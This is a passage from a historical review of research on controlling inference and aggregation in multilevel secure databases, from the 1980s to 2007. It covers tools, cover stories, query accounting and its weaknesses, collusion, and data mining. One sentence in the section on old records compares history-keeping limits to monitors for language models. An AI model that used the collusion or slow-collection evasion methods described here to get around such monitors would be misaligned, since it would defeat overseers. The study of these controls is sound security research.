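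This limit is different from the one Goguen and Meseguer described. In Su's problem, the rules of inference are known and finite, so a program that tried every assignment of labels would eventually finish, though it might take far too long. The later *Inference Detection in Database Systems* describes a similar limit. It calls the inference problem NP-complete in general, because the problem includes tasks such as deciding whether two logical expressions are equivalent. The system it presents looks for only five types of inference.

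Tools could still be useful despite both results, because designers could accept labels that were good but not the best possible, and look only for common kinds of channel.

### Tools for finding and blocking channels

SRI's tool, the Database Inference System Security Tool or DISSECT, checked the design of a database before anyone used it. It read the tables' definitions and labels, and looked for pairs of tables connected both by a HIGH link and by a separate route of LOW links. In one of the team's examples, LOW users were not supposed to know the mission of the flight that left for a given place at a given time. But one LOW table listed departure times and destinations by flight number, and another listed missions by flight number, so any user could match them. DISSECT would highlight the route on a diagram, and the designer could close it by making the table of missions HIGH.

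The secret was still not safe after that change, because a third LOW table listed each flight's cargo, and someone who saw the cargo might guess the mission. Nothing in the design connected cargoes with missions, so the SRI team wanted the tool to prompt the designer for relationships of this kind. But a database with 200 columns has 19,900 pairs of columns, and the team expected that questions about every pair would be far too burdensome.

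Ashby and colleagues report that the finished DISSECT prototype found routes through explicit links and through pairs of columns that held the same kind of value, such as dates, which a user could match even if the designer had never intended it. The designer had to declare which columns overlapped. The prototype could also choose which labels to raise, once the designer had set a penalty for raising each one. But the designer still had to judge whether a LOW route revealed the same relationship as the HIGH link. For example, one route from employees to projects might show who works on a project and another who once applied to join it, and only the first would reveal a secret list of staff. Because DISSECT worked mainly from the table definitions, it would also miss a channel that depended on the stored values, such as one that existed only because a single flight left that day.

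Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville instead started with the facts that needed protection, which their model, AERIE, required a security officer to name. It would then search the database's design, its data and a store of specialist knowledge for ways to infer each one. In one of their examples, a supply database shows that a base ordered a part that fits only one type of radar. A clerk who knows about radars can infer that the base has that type, though no record lists the radar.

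Merlin, the program they wrote to test their methods, did much less. It used functional dependencies to find a second route between two columns, then compared the labels on the two routes. Ashby and colleagues report that it examined only the database's design and missed genuine inferences. The researchers planned to go beyond functional dependencies and to examine stored data. They also had nothing to test their tools on, since organisations with real secrets were unlikely to lend them, so they wrote another program, Genie. It simulated the activities of a small imaginary world and recorded them in a database, including inferences for a tool to find.

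Bhavani Thuraisingham and her colleagues at MITRE built a controller that worked while people were using the database, and attached it to a commercial system, Hewlett-Packard's Allbase. When a user asked a question, the controller consulted rules about what was secret and in which circumstances, the records it had already released, and any outside knowledge that staff had entered. It could then rewrite the question to exclude the dangerous records, or remove items from the answer. For example, if a rule made names and salaries HIGH in combination, the controller could give a LOW user either list but not the two together.

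Checking every rule for every question could slow the answers, so the team wrote a second program to apply the simpler rules when staff entered data. The right labels were then already in place when a question came in. The team also produced a tool that used the rules to suggest minimum labels during design, and worked on extending the controller to several databases on a network.

The controller took earlier answers into account, which DISSECT and Merlin could not do. But it could block only inferences that somebody had foreseen and written into a rule. At the 1991 workshop, LouAnna Notargiacomo of MITRE asked how anyone could verify that such rules, and the program that interprets them, were correct. No theory for doing so existed. Lunt added that somebody would have to check the rules against the organisation's real policy, which was also hard. Each new rule might also invalidate the security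 rating the system had earned without it. Notargiacomo suggested that one safe use of such rules would be to advise a person deciding whether to raise or lower a label.

### When a refusal gives the secret away

A system that withholds data may reveal something by doing so. The example in the workshop discussion recorded in the Burns volume was a rule that all flights to Baghdad are Top Secret. Suppose the system enforces the rule by rejecting any such flight that a LOW user tries to enter, or by accepting it and then raising its label so that the user can no longer see it. A user who enters flights to several cities and sees that only the Baghdad ones are rejected or disappear has discovered the rule.

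A refusal can also reveal a number. Jajodia imagined a LOW value A, a secret value B, and a rule known to everyone that the two must add up to less than 20. A LOW user who reads that A is 15 learns that B is below 5. A LOW user who is allowed to change A can learn more. If the system rejects 15 but accepts 14, then B is at least 5 and less than 6, so it must be 5 if it is a whole number. A designer can stop this by classifying the rule as HIGH and no longer applying it to what LOW users enter, but some of their entries will then break the rule.

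A list of harmless names can leak a secret if the system uses HIGH data to compile it. In another of Jajodia's examples, everybody may see which employees work on which projects, but the table that gives the type of certain projects is secret. A LOW user asks for all employees whose projects appear in the secret table. Every name in the answer is LOW, but the list reveals who works on the projects in the secret table. The system can easily prevent this by answering LOW users from LOW data alone.

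That remedy does not work when a LOW user adds a record. Each record in a table needs a unique key, such as a flight number. Suppose a HIGH user has entered flight 207, and a LOW user who cannot see it tries to enter a different flight 207. If the system rejects the entry, the LOW user learns that a hidden flight exists. If the new record replaces the old one, the LOW user unknowingly destroys HIGH data. The SeaView team considered allowing this replacement but later dropped the idea. In 1987, Denning and her SeaView colleagues proposed keeping both records and treating the label as part of the key. The database would then hold a LOW flight 207 and a HIGH flight 207, an arrangement known as polyinstantiation.

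The LOW user now learns nothing, but the HIGH user sees two records for what may be one flight. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which was building such a system in 1991, assumed that HIGH data were more accurate and showed only those to HIGH users. It was harder to decide what should happen when a HIGH user changed a flight that existed in both versions, and researchers at SRI and George Mason University proposed different answers. Jajodia suggested avoiding this by having a HIGH user log in at LOW and mark a record as restricted, so that LOW users could no longer change it. Bill Maimone of Oracle told the workshop that keeping a database both secret and consistent was much more complicated than designers expected. Oracle's secure product let customers choose, for each table, whether to give up secrecy or consistency.

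Once a database can hold two versions of a fact, an organisation can deliberately put a false one where LOW users will see it. The Military Airlift Command wanted to do this for its missions, so that LOW users would see a false destination. Leonard Binns, in *Inference and Cover Stories*, explains that leaving the entry blank may not be enough, because a user who finds the cargo missing from one flight's record will wonder why and may start to piece the answer together from other sources. A cover story, such as a cargo of food on a plane that carries weapons, is meant to satisfy that curiosity. A cover story can also be true but less specific, as when LOW users learn that a plane carries equipment and users with a higher clearance learn that the equipment is electronic.

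Binns describes two ways a cover story can fail. In the first, the user can tell that it is false. In his example, the LOW record of a flight describes it as a mission to take medical supplies to Europe. But other LOW tables give the flight's pilot, the pilot's unit, and the type of mission that the unit flies, which is reconnaissance. The story does no harm here, but it doesn't hide the flight's purpose from a user who checks those tables. To fix this, the organisation could invent a second story about the pilot or the unit, or redesign the tables.

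In the other kind of failure, the cover story itself contains information that leads to the secret. Suppose a unit specialises in Russian, but its LOW record gives its specialty only as "language". The record also includes the unit's real telephone number, because a cover story needs some truth to be plausible or useful, and no rule makes the number secret. A user can look up the number in the staff directory to find who works there, then check a table of qualifications and see that they studied Russian. Binns devised a formal test that looks for any item in a cover story that a user could trace through LOW data to the concealed fact. In this example, the test identifies the telephone number, which then needs its own cover story. He warned that a database could pass the test and still be open to every other kind of inference.

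A database that protects a secret must choose between refusing to answer and answering falsely. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet examined this choice in 1983, and Biskup and Bonatti returned to it about two decades later. Suppose users know that the system must not reveal whether a flight is going to Oslo. If it truthfully answers "no" for flights to other places and refuses to answer for flights to Oslo, users can infer that a refusal means "yes". To keep the secret by refusing, it must refuse for every flight, including the many for which the true answer would do no harm.

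A system that lies can answer "no" every time, but its answers have to be consistent. Suppose that flights to Bergen are secret as well, and a user asks about each city in turn and gets two denials. If the user then asks whether the flight is going to either Oslo or Bergen, a truthful "yes" would expose one of the denials as a lie. The system therefore has to treat the combined statement as a secret too, and the more secrets there are, the more of a user's possible questions it has to answer falsely. Honest LOW users get the same false answers and may rely on them when making plans, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to ask someone with a clearance.

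## Classifying relationships and quantities of data, 1986 to 1996

An organisation that uses a cover story has already decided which fact to hide, but to deal with aggregation it must first decide which combinations of harmless facts to restrict. Ashby and colleagues point out that the owner of the data can define such a combination in almost any way, to protect almost any fact, so only the owner can specify it. In 1991, F. Cuppens devised a logic for proving whether a set of rules protects a given collection, but someone has to specify the collection first. The chances of protecting it then depended on whether the secret was a relationship between items or came from the number of items.

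### Putting the link in its own table

Dorothy Denning in 1986 and Teresa Lunt in 1989 both proposed what became the usual remedy for data association, a separate HIGH table for the link. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, in their paper in the Burns volume, applied it to salaries like this:

| Table | Label | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | LOW | employee number, name, address |
| Salaries | LOW | salary number, salary |
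| Employee-salaries | HIGH | employee number, salary number |

The employee numbers are unrelated to the salary numbers, so a LOW user can print both LOW tables without learning who earns what. Only the HIGH table connects employee 31 with salary 807. A HIGH user who looks up a colleague's salary has to go through that table, so the system automatically labels the answer HIGH. The ordinary access check is enough here because the link between employee and salary is now stored in its own record, which can be labeled.

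The same design works for relationships between different kinds of things. Ashby and colleagues describe an imaginary technology company that wants to hide which client sponsors which project. A designer would normally enter the sponsor in the project's record. In the safer design, a separate HIGH table records which client sponsors each project, and the client and project lists keep their lower labels.

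The designer has to know that the relationship itself needs protection. As Lunt (1990) reports in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, Gary Smith of George Mason University told a 1989 workshop that data are rarely secret in isolation. The number 17.3 means nothing by itself, but it may be secret as the yield of a particular weapon. If an organisation marks its employees' skills Secret, it may want to hide which skills it has, or only which employee has which skill. Putting the matches in a separate table protects them but leaves the list of skills open. Smith noted that most of the systems then under development could not record which of these the organisation meant to hide.

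The remedy also fails if one of the LOW tables contains something that identifies the person, as happened when a designer added start dates to the salary table. Even if three employees started on the same day, a user who knows that date can narrow each one's salary to three possibilities.

Besides moving the start date to the employee table, Garvey and colleagues suggested giving it its own LOW table. That table has to use the employee number, because using the salary number would keep the dates attached to the salaries and leave the channel open. Garvey and colleagues called columns like the start date "almost keys" because they nearly identify a record without being designed to. A designer needs to know which columns these are, but the database usually doesn't contain that information.

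Lunt had noticed another leak in 1989. If the employee and salary tables are in the same order, a user can match them line by line. In the Burns volume, Yazun Al-Eifan and T. Y. Lin proposed a form of entropy to measure how well shuffled a list was. Five items in their original order scored 2.025, and the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 scored 0. This example casts doubt on their view that the measure captured the ordinary idea of randomness, because the order that scored 0 is the original with the last two items moved to the front. A user who knew one employee's salary and guessed how the list had been rearranged could match the other four.

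### Withholding what every sensitive set needs

A link table suits a secret made of two matching items. Lin, who worked at California State University, Northridge, studied larger combinations. His paper in Lunt's volume starts from the usual rule that a collection takes the highest label of any item in it. An aggregation problem exists when the organisation wants the collection to have a different label. Lin called an aggregate "simple" if the whole set needs a higher label but no smaller part of it does, so removing any one item removes the need for the higher label.

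Ashby and colleagues illustrate the method he built on this with ten items that form four sensitive sets:

- A, B, C
- A, C, F
- D, F, Y, Z
- E, F, G, H

A user who obtains every item in any one of these sets has learned a secret. F belongs to every set except {A, B, C}, which contains A. If the designer labels A and F HIGH, the other eight items can stay LOW and no LOW user can complete a set. B or C would work in place of A, although Ashby and colleagues do not mention B. Labeling a single item HIGH would not be enough, because no item belongs to all four sets.

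The designer can instead release A and F and withhold the other eight. Both sets are equally safe to release, and this one may be better if people need A and F for their work. Under this method, the owner of the data decides which set to release.

Unlike most other controls, withholding items in this way works against collusion. Any number of LOW users can pool everything they can read, and A and F will still be missing. The system doesn't need to record who has read what. The protection fails if someone can learn or deduce A or F from another source. The method also requires a complete list of the sensitive sets, and when the list is long, it can be hard to find the smallest group of items to withhold. This is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete, like Su's labelling problem.

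Nested sets were more difficult. In one of Lin's examples, six items are unclassified individually, but the first two together are Confidential, the first four are Secret and all six are Top Secret. His procedure ends by removing all six from general circulation and letting a special authority control their release. That authority would be a security officer in SeaView and a program in another design, LOCK Data Views. Lin found neither arrangement very satisfactory, and doubted whether the program could handle an item that belonged to several sets.

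A collection can also need a lower label than its parts. In another of Lin's examples, the number of US troops in each of five European cities is classified, but officials want to give the press the total, which is 2,331. This makes the database a statistical one, with the same weakness. A user who can also get the total for four of the cities, 1,831, can subtract to find that the fifth has 500 troops.

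An organisation without a multilevel database can protect a link table with ordinary permissions, which let named users read it. Permissions are weaker than labels, because anyone who can read the table can pass a copy to someone who cannot. They can still restrict budget, sales and cost figures to different users. But they cannot prevent a budget clerk from reading all the budget figures, which is a problem of cardinal aggregation if the full set is sensitive.

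### Choosing a limit

A cardinal aggregation rule needs a threshold, and nobody could show which number was right. The army guides that classified any set of more than five records as secret did the same for any total or average calculated from more than five records. At the 1991 workshop, Victoria Ashby described some proposals for enforcing this. The database could refuse to calculate totals and averages for LOW users, or allow no more than five records into a calculation. It could also accept only queries that designers had written in advance and checked against the rule. None of these would prevent a LOW user from reading five records on Monday and another five on Tuesday. Bill Maimone of Oracle suggested monitoring LOW users and raising an alarm if one requested too many records.

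The right limit is hard to set because the harm seldom depends only on how many entries a person collects. Ashby and colleagues discuss a list of US Army organisations in which each entry is unclassified but the whole list is classified. If the purpose is to hide the army's ability to fight, the entries for combat units reveal it, and those for civilian organisations matter much less. But a person who collected only the entries for communications units might be able to estimate the army's fighting strength, and the same may be true of other types of unit. A limit on the number of entries may therefore be strict enough for one selection but far too generous for another.

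Knowing exactly what the rule is meant to protect is also not enough to set the number. The imaginary technology company wants to hide which critical technologies it works on. One employee's degree reveals little about this, but the degrees of the whole staff might reveal a lot. Ashby and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the dangerous quantity is ten employees, ten per cent of them, or everyone on a particular project.

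Classifying data by its value could also reveal classified information. The 1989 workshop considered a rule that made salaries above $75,000 Secret and left lower ones unclassified. If everyone then gets a ten per cent rise, some people disappear from the unclassified table. Their colleagues learn that these people now earn more than $75,000, and anyone who remembers an old salary can calculate the new one.

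Even an agreed limit is hard to enforce. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, a database holds 1,000 items, and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The designer divides the items into ten blocks of 100 and lets each user read three blocks. No user can then exceed the limit, and the system doesn't have to keep a history of what each user has read. But a user who needs a single harmless item from a fourth block can't read it. The arrangement is also hard to maintain if the data or the staff change quickly.

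Two users can defeat it by pooling their blocks. If one has blocks 1 to 3 and the other has blocks 4 to 6, they hold 600 items between them, twice the limit. Even if they have two blocks in common, they hold 400. Four users with suitable blocks can assemble all 1,000 items.

To prevent this, the designer would have to give everyone the same three blocks, so that no LOW user could read the other 700 items. In a multilevel database, the designer can label those 700 items HIGH. Lin's method leads to the same result, because every group of 301 items is a sensitive set and the only way to break all of them is to withhold 700 items. Protecting against collusion here means withholding seven items out of ten, compared with two out of ten in his example.

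### The cost of other controls

An organisation that could not withhold so much had several alternatives. One was to make people use views, which are stored queries that show part of a database without giving access to the tables underneath. A view might show how many people work in a department but not their names, or return only a few directory entries at a time. Ashby and colleagues thought that views would stop casual browsing but not a persistent attacker. An ordinary view keeps no record of what a user has already seen, so the user can collect the whole directory by repeating the query for different entries. Views that give totals are vulnerable to the methods used to attack statistical databases.

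J. Wilson proposed in 1988 that each view should carry a label reflecting how much of the collection it shows. A view of a few entries might be LOW, and a view of most of the directory would be HIGH. Users could get round this by writing their own queries, so the system would have to treat the answers as HIGH until a person had reviewed them. Staff could turn common queries into new views, but the reviewing would soon become a burden if users often needed new queries. LOW users might also learn from the labels that a sensitive collection exists, and they could still assemble it from the smaller views.

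Another option was to answer all the queries and check the logs later for anyone who had requested an abnormal number of entries. This doesn't inconvenience honest users, but it detects a collection only after someone has made it. In 1996 few programs could analyse the logs, and security officers usually did it by hand, long afterwards. Ashby and colleagues doubted that an administrator would have the time or ability to spot an attempt that wasn't obvious. A determined adversary could avoid detection by collecting slowly.

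The simplest option was to give the whole database the label of its most sensitive collection. Every user then has clearance for that collection, so it doesn't matter how much anyone reads. But people without the clearance lose access to all the individual items, which are harmless by themselves and may be most of the data. Someone also has to review each item, usually on paper, before it can leave the system at its proper level. Ashby and colleagues considered this option practical only if few items would otherwise have had a lower label.

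A variant makes review routine. All the data start at HIGH, and a reviewer releases single items to LOW users who ask for them, much as a switchboard operator gives a caller one number but not the directory. The operator can check that the caller at least knows the employee's name and workplace. Similarly, the reviewer can consider whether a user needs an item and how many that user has already had. Each item goes only to the person who asked for it. This method limits quantity and allows some judgement about purpose, but a reviewer must handle every request, so it becomes impractical when there are many.

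### Systems that kept a history

To do the reviewer's job automatically, a system has to keep a record of what it has released to each user, as the audit expert did for sums in statistical databases. The Chinese Wall policy, a well-known security rule that D. F. Brewer and M. J. Nash described in 1989, already relied on such a record. It applies to financial analysts who advise companies. An analyst may begin with any company, but after seeing its confidential plans may not advise its competitors.

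Ashby and colleagues explain that people sometimes mistake this for an aggregation problem. The plans of two rival airlines are no more sensitive together than separately, and the rule is meant to keep an analyst from using one client's secrets to advise another. The rule is also easier to apply than one about quantity. The firm only has to list the groups of competing companies, and once an analyst chooses one company in a group, the others are off limits.

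LOCK Data Views used a history of earlier answers to control aggregation. Honeywell's Secure Computing Technology Center designed it to run on LOCK, a secure computer system intended to meet class A1 requirements. Administrators could write constraints that labeled a whole collection without changing the labels on its items. After preparing an answer, the system checked it against the constraints and this history. Once LOW users had drawn on enough files to expose a secret, the system raised the level of the answer, the file or the process running the query. Raising the file's level protects the secret most firmly, but also denies the file to LOW users who have asked for very little.

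Jajodia, in the Burns volume, wrote that keeping histories might also deter attacks if people expected the system to discover them. But he thought the method might be too cumbersome in practice. It would also detect only a few types of inference, because it relies on attacks always showing up as abnormal behaviour in the records.

Motro and colleagues proposed a more exact form of accounting in 1994. They wanted to stop users who "nibble" at a secret with queries that don't look like requests for it, or who break a large request into smaller, less conspicuous ones. In their method, an administrator describes each group of records that needs protection, such as the people who work in room 307 of building 1. The system stores the size of the group, the number of its records a user may see, and the number each user has already seen. Before answering a query, it calculates how many new records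 the answer would add to the user's count, and it refuses the query if the count would exceed the limit.

The system keeps a description of the records each user has seen, built from the conditions in the user's earlier queries, so it does not need to store the records themselves. When it counts a new answer, it leaves out anything that fits the description, so a user who asks for the same entry twice uses up only one entry of the allowance. The method also covers other descriptions of the same people. If everyone in Division A works in building 1, and the administrator has protected the staff of that building, the system protects Division A as well.

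Two years later, the same researchers described two ways round this accounting. Marks, Motro and Jajodia, in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, use an imaginary directory of ten people, which includes these six:

| Name | Building | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 1 | 455 |
| Helmick | 1 | 307 |
| Jones | 1 | 307 |
| Sheets | 1 | 455 |
| Stevenson | 1 | 305 |
| Long | 2 | 307 |

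Suppose a user wants to know who works in room 307 of building 1. The user asks for the names of everyone in building 1 and gets five, then asks who works in rooms 305 and 455 of that building and gets Stevenson, Brown and Sheets. That leaves Helmick and Jones. The 1994 method did not count the list for the building because it left out the room numbers. It also did not count the lists for the other two rooms, because nobody on them could be in room 307. The user could also have asked separately for everyone in building 1 and everyone in a room numbered 307, since only Helmick and Jones are on both lists.

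The revised method counts every answer that identifies members of the protected group, even if the answer doesn't show that they are members. The list for building 1 counts as two entries toward the limit, because two of the people on it work in room 307. If the limit is one, the system refuses to give the list. Marks and colleagues argue that no series of queries from one user can get past the limit, though a user may still infer something from outside knowledge. Their argument applies to a database with a single table whose contents don't change. It covers queries for exact matches, such as a given room number, but not for ranges, such as salaries below a given figure.

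The stricter accounting can conflict with an organisation's other needs. If the organisation has to publish the list of everyone in building 1, users can again subtract the people in other rooms. Marks and colleagues' solution is to protect the whole building, so that queries about the other rooms count too. They also advise treating a column that almost identifies people, as start dates did in the salary table, as if it were a name.

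Refusals can reveal a secret here too, because they depend on who really works in room 307. If a user has reached the limit for that room and the system refuses to identify the person at a certain mail stop, the user can conclude that the person works there. Marks and colleagues considered returning as many records as the user's allowance still permitted instead of refusing the whole query. But someone would then have to decide which records to leave out and whether to tell the user that any were missing.

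### Old records and colluding users

Even if a system counts each user's lookups exactly, its designers must decide how long to keep the count. Designers of modern monitors for language models face the same question. Suppose a directory has 1,000 entries and each user is limited to 300. If the system deletes its histories after a year, a user who takes 300 new entries each year will have the whole directory in the fourth year. If it never deletes them, an employee who looks up two new entries a week will reach the limit in about three years without doing anything suspicious. After that, the system will refuse the employee any new entry.

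Keeping histories for longer also means storing and checking more of them, which Ashby and colleagues listed among the drawbacks of LOCK Data Views. It might be reasonable to discard some of this history, since telephone numbers go out of date and may no longer help an adversary. Marks and colleagues left this for future work, including what to do when the database deletes a record that a user has already seen.

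Neither system prevented collusion. Marks and colleagues wrote that their method remained vulnerable to groups of users, because each user has a separate account. Four users with allowances of 300 can still collect the whole directory. An agency that feared a group of ten would have to reduce each person's allowance to 30, and the employee who looks up two new numbers a week would reach that limit in 15 weeks. If the agency kept one account for all users, they could see only 300 entries among them. The other 700 would in effect be labelled HIGH, and the earliest queries would determine which 700 they were.

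### Unsound rules or useful compromises

In 1996, Ashby and colleagues wrote that designers could already solve data association, but that enforcing rules about quantity effectively still needed research. They suggested that the rules themselves might be part of the difficulty, because some researchers considered such rules fundamentally unsound. For this view they cited a position paper that Catherine Meadows had written for the 1990 workshop in the same series.

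The examples support this view. A limit of 300 is as arbitrary as the army's limit of five. It also applies to each person separately, although an adversary gains as much from two people with 300 different entries each as from one person with 600. A better rule would specify the fact that needs protection and restrict whatever reveals it. But that is the inference problem again, which had no general solution either.

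Ashby and colleagues defended the rules as a compromise between secrecy and getting work done. The army, for example, could not operate efficiently if information about each of its units were classified. They said most such rules exist because an organisation needs to work with outsiders, and this work may involve mostly unclassified information.

This defence explains why an organisation would adopt such a rule, but it doesn't answer the objection that a computer cannot enforce it well. The rule is more useful as an instruction to staff. Even if it would never stop a patient spy, the agency benefits because an employee who knows the full directory is classified will not leave a copy in a hotel room or send one to a supplier.

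## What the database researchers concluded, 1991 to 2007

In 1991, after almost a decade of research on multilevel databases, Sushil Jajodia reviewed the methods for controlling inference in his paper in the Burns volume. Some methods ruled out inferences by design, some detected and blocked possible inferences, and some allowed inferences too small to matter. He thought they could be extremely useful, but called a complete and applicable solution "an elusive goal" and wrote that the problem should generally be considered open.

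Garvey, Lunt and Stickel were more hopeful in the same volume. They wrote that designers could solve many inference problems by structuring and labelling their tables well, but they expected inference to become a bigger problem as databases stored more relationships between facts. The workshop closed with a call for a new research agenda for the coming decade, and the next volume in the series included Leonard Binns's paper *Inference: A Research Agenda*.

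In 1996, Ashby and colleagues concluded that no mechanism inside a database system could completely solve either inference or aggregation, because both depend on what the data mean to the organisation. They found that designers could handle data association but could not yet enforce limits on quantity. For inference in general, the researchers offered only tools that help a designer find weaknesses.

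They argued, in part, that people draw conclusions in too many ways for a program to anticipate. They listed seven of these ways, including analogy, rules of thumb, and realising from a passing mention that something exists. Woodall and Brereton (2010), in *A systematic literature review of inference strategies*, later found 127 strategies for inferring secrets in 63 publications. The count depends on how finely the strategies are divided, but the detection systems of the 1990s looked for only a few.

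The conclusions of 1991 and 1996 are not independent. Jajodia wrote the first, and he and Victoria Ashby wrote the initial version of the second, although three authors at another company wrote the final version.

### Proofs and judgements

These verdicts were judgements from experience. Researchers had proved narrower results: trackers exist in almost any useful statistical database, no program can always establish that a database is safe when the rules of inference are general enough, and choosing the best labels is NP-complete. None of these results shows that a particular secret is impossible to protect. Lin's method, which withholds an item from every sensitive set, protects even against users who collude, provided they cannot get the withheld items elsewhere.

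The broader conclusion rested mainly on the problem of what users know from outside the database. Donald Marks had found a guarantee that did not depend on this knowledge, but it covered only some inferences. For the rest, researchers would have needed a precise description of what users know, which Jajodia considered impossible to get. This is a strong reason to doubt that a complete solution exists, but nobody had proved that one is impossible.

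### Who was left responsible

Neither the 1985 evaluation criteria nor the later documents that applied them to networks and databases set requirements for inference or aggregation. The National Computer Security Center left both problems out of the database document, published in 1991, because no technique had yet gained broad acceptance. It covered them in separate reports instead and warned that nothing in those reports should be read as criteria.

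Ashby and colleagues assigned the work to the developer of each system, the agency that bought it, and the officials who certified and accredited it. Certification is a technical assessment of the finished system, and accreditation is a formal decision to accept the risk of running it.

The classification guides that Ashby had reviewed were too general to help designers who had to label individual records and values. Teams that had proposed systems or built prototypes dealt with aggregation through improvised controls, often written for a single application.

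Approving the software also could not permanently rule out dangerous inferences. A security officer might find and remove every one in a database, but an authorised user could create a new one the next day with an ordinary update, even if the software still worked exactly as it had during the assessment.

### Naming the secret and managing the risk

Ashby and colleagues advised an organisation to begin by writing down the facts it wanted to protect. Many organisations instead began by putting labels on tables, so a designer could not tell whether a label protected the right thing. Listing facts does not raise the aggregation problem, which appears only when someone tries to protect a fact with a rule about a collection. Motro and colleagues had similarly argued in 1994 that an organisation should be able to specify the secrets it wants to protect.

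If the operators of the communications network have written down that they want to hide its temporary weak point, they can ask which outages would reveal it. This is more useful than asking how many reports one person may read.

The organisation next looks for ways someone could learn each secret and considers who would try. Ashby and colleagues thought the main threat was an insider with authorised access to part of the data. The organisation then estimates how likely an attack is and chooses its controls. Some controls prevent an inference, while others only make it harder or help detect it. The aim is to reach an acceptable level of risk without spending too much money, slowing work too much or making the data much less useful.

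In 1998, LiWu Chang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory tried to make this trade-off more systematic. Chang and Moskowitz, in *Parsimonious Downgrading and Decision Trees Applied to the Inference Problem*, imagine an organisation that gives LOW users a table of nine people. It lists their hair colour, height and weight, whether they used sun lotion, and whether they got sunburned. The organisation withholds only the last entry for Tony. These are the rows for the blonde people, without height and weight:

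| Name | Used lotion | Burned |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary | no | yes |
| Janet | yes | no |
| Tipper | no | yes |
| Paula | yes | no |
| Tony | no | withheld |

All the other blonde people who used no lotion got burned, so Tony probably did too. A program can find this rule by building a decision tree, which repeatedly divides the records by whichever column leaves the least uncertainty about the result. For the eight complete rows, the uncertainty about who got burned starts at about 0.95 bits. Dividing by hair colour reduces it to 0.5, compared with 0.61 for lotion, 0.69 for height and 0.94 for weight, so the program starts with hair colour. The people with brown hair did not burn and the one redhead did, so only the blonde group needs dividing again, and lotion determines the result for all four of them.

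The organisation can remove the rule by also withholding the lotion entries for Hillary and Tipper. If LOW users need one of those entries, it can withhold only the other, which leaves one case supporting the rule instead of two. Chang and Moskowitz proposed giving each withheld entry a penalty for the harm to LOW users' work, and comparing the total penalty with the gain in secrecy. They acknowledged that neither quantity was yet well defined.

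Their method also considers only rules that LOW users could derive from the released table. With both lotion entries blank, the table still shows that Tony used none, so anyone who knows what sun lotion is for would suspect that he got burned.

### The decline of multilevel products

Vendors abandoned multilevel databases before anyone had solved these problems. Moses Garuba of Royal Holloway, University of London, reported that vendors no longer directly supported them, although existing customers still relied on them and had asked for support. In *Performance study of a COTS Distributed DBMS adapted for multilevel security* (2004), Garuba tried to build a replacement from an ordinary database that spreads its data over several computers. Each computer held data at one security level, and the system dropped any request to a computer the user was not cleared for.

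This restored the access check but did not address inference. Garuba also compared ways of dividing the data and found that performance fell most when individual values had their own levels, as in SeaView.

The end of vendor support does not show that inference cannot be controlled. The products enforced labels and could have sold badly even if inference had been easy to prevent. Some research projects, such as Ford Aerospace's inference controller, also ended before anyone could learn how well they would have worked.

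### Data mining

Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of data, made the problem harder. Clifton (1996) pointed out that it automates inference, so a snooper no longer has to think of the connection between two facts. Data mining also finds rules that are only sometimes true. A competitor who learned that A implies B in a quarter of cases could harm a business, but Clifton thought existing techniques would overlook such a rule because it is not strictly true. Garvey and colleagues had considered uncertain conclusions, but only about secrets already identified.

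Clifton saw limits on aggregation as one possible defence, since a program needs a lot of data to find reliable patterns. But even an organisation that could enforce a limit would not know where to set it. He envied statistical database researchers for having a strong notion of "how much is too much", although his aim was the reverse of theirs, to let people see individual records while preventing them from generalising about the whole.

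Four years later, Clifton provided part of an answer. He used results from pattern recognition theory to calculate how small a sample must be to prevent data mining tools from getting reliable results. An organisation can use such a limit without listing every pattern someone might find, which makes it better founded than the army's limit of five records. But it does not protect the individual records in the sample, and colluding users could combine different samples into one large enough to give reliable results.

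By 2002, data mining researchers were also studying inference. *The Inference Problem*, a survey by Farkas and Jajodia (2002), appeared in the data mining periodical SIGKDD Explorations. The same issue included *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* by Bhavani Thuraisingham, who had led the work on MITRE's inference controller. She treated the threat to privacy from data mining as a variation of the inference problem, at a time when interest in using data mining against terrorism was growing.

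Chen (2005) reviewed the whole field in a master's thesis at Lakehead University in Canada, *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*. Chen judged that users could easily get round the simple controls for statistical databases, and that the strong controls were often too complex or suited only to special cases such as the census. In multilevel databases, changing the design to prevent inference often meant classifying too much. Checking the stored data at each query let organisations release more, but took a lot of computation.

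Chen also noted that defences against data mining can fail when a person finds a pattern in one database and applies it to another. It is unrealistic to expect the owners of all related databases to enforce the same policy, so each owner might check its own data carefully and still miss the inference.

The thesis presented two new methods, one of which gave users access keys that would prevent them from completing an inference. But that method starts only after someone has identified all the inference channels in the database, which earlier researchers had found to be the hardest part.

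### Using the web to estimate outside knowledge

In 2007, three researchers proposed a way to search for channels that depend on outside knowledge. Staddon, Golle and Zimny, in *Web-Based Inference Detection*, knew of no earlier system that took account of such knowledge systematically. Their idea was to use the public web as a substitute for it. Suppose an organisation plans to release some documents, C, and R is everything already public. If K stands for all that a reader can work out from a set of documents, the new inferences are

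Diff(C, R) = K(C ∪ R) − (K(C) ∪ K(R)).

These are the conclusions a reader can draw from the two sets together but from neither alone. Nobody can calculate K in full, so the program approximates it. It picks out the most distinctive words in the documents, searches the web for combinations of them, and checks the pages it finds for sensitive words. A person then reviews the results.

One of their examples was a biography that the FBI had released after removing the subject's name. It still contained the words "Saudi", "magnate" and "half-brother", and a web search for them led to pages about Osama bin Laden's family.

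For a larger test, the researchers took the Wikipedia biographies of 234 people from California and 106 from Illinois, and removed the names. The program searched for up to 20 distinctive words from each biography and looked for the person's name in the first three results outside Wikipedia. Ten words or fewer were enough to identify almost everyone. But people with Wikipedia biographies are unusually well documented, and some of the results were probably copies of the biographies, so an ordinary person writing anonymously might be harder to find.

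The team also tested whether the program could recognise words that suggest a medical condition. They took 30 words from Wikipedia's article on alcoholism and searched for all 435 possible pairs. The top result mentioned alcohol or alcoholism for 48 per cent of these pairs, compared with 9 per cent for pairs of general medical terms. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because about a quarter of the pairs included "alcohol", "alcoholism", "alcoholic" or "alcoholics". More usefully, the program also flagged naltrexone and acamprosate, two drugs used to treat alcoholism, whose names someone removing references to drinking from a patient's file might not recognise.

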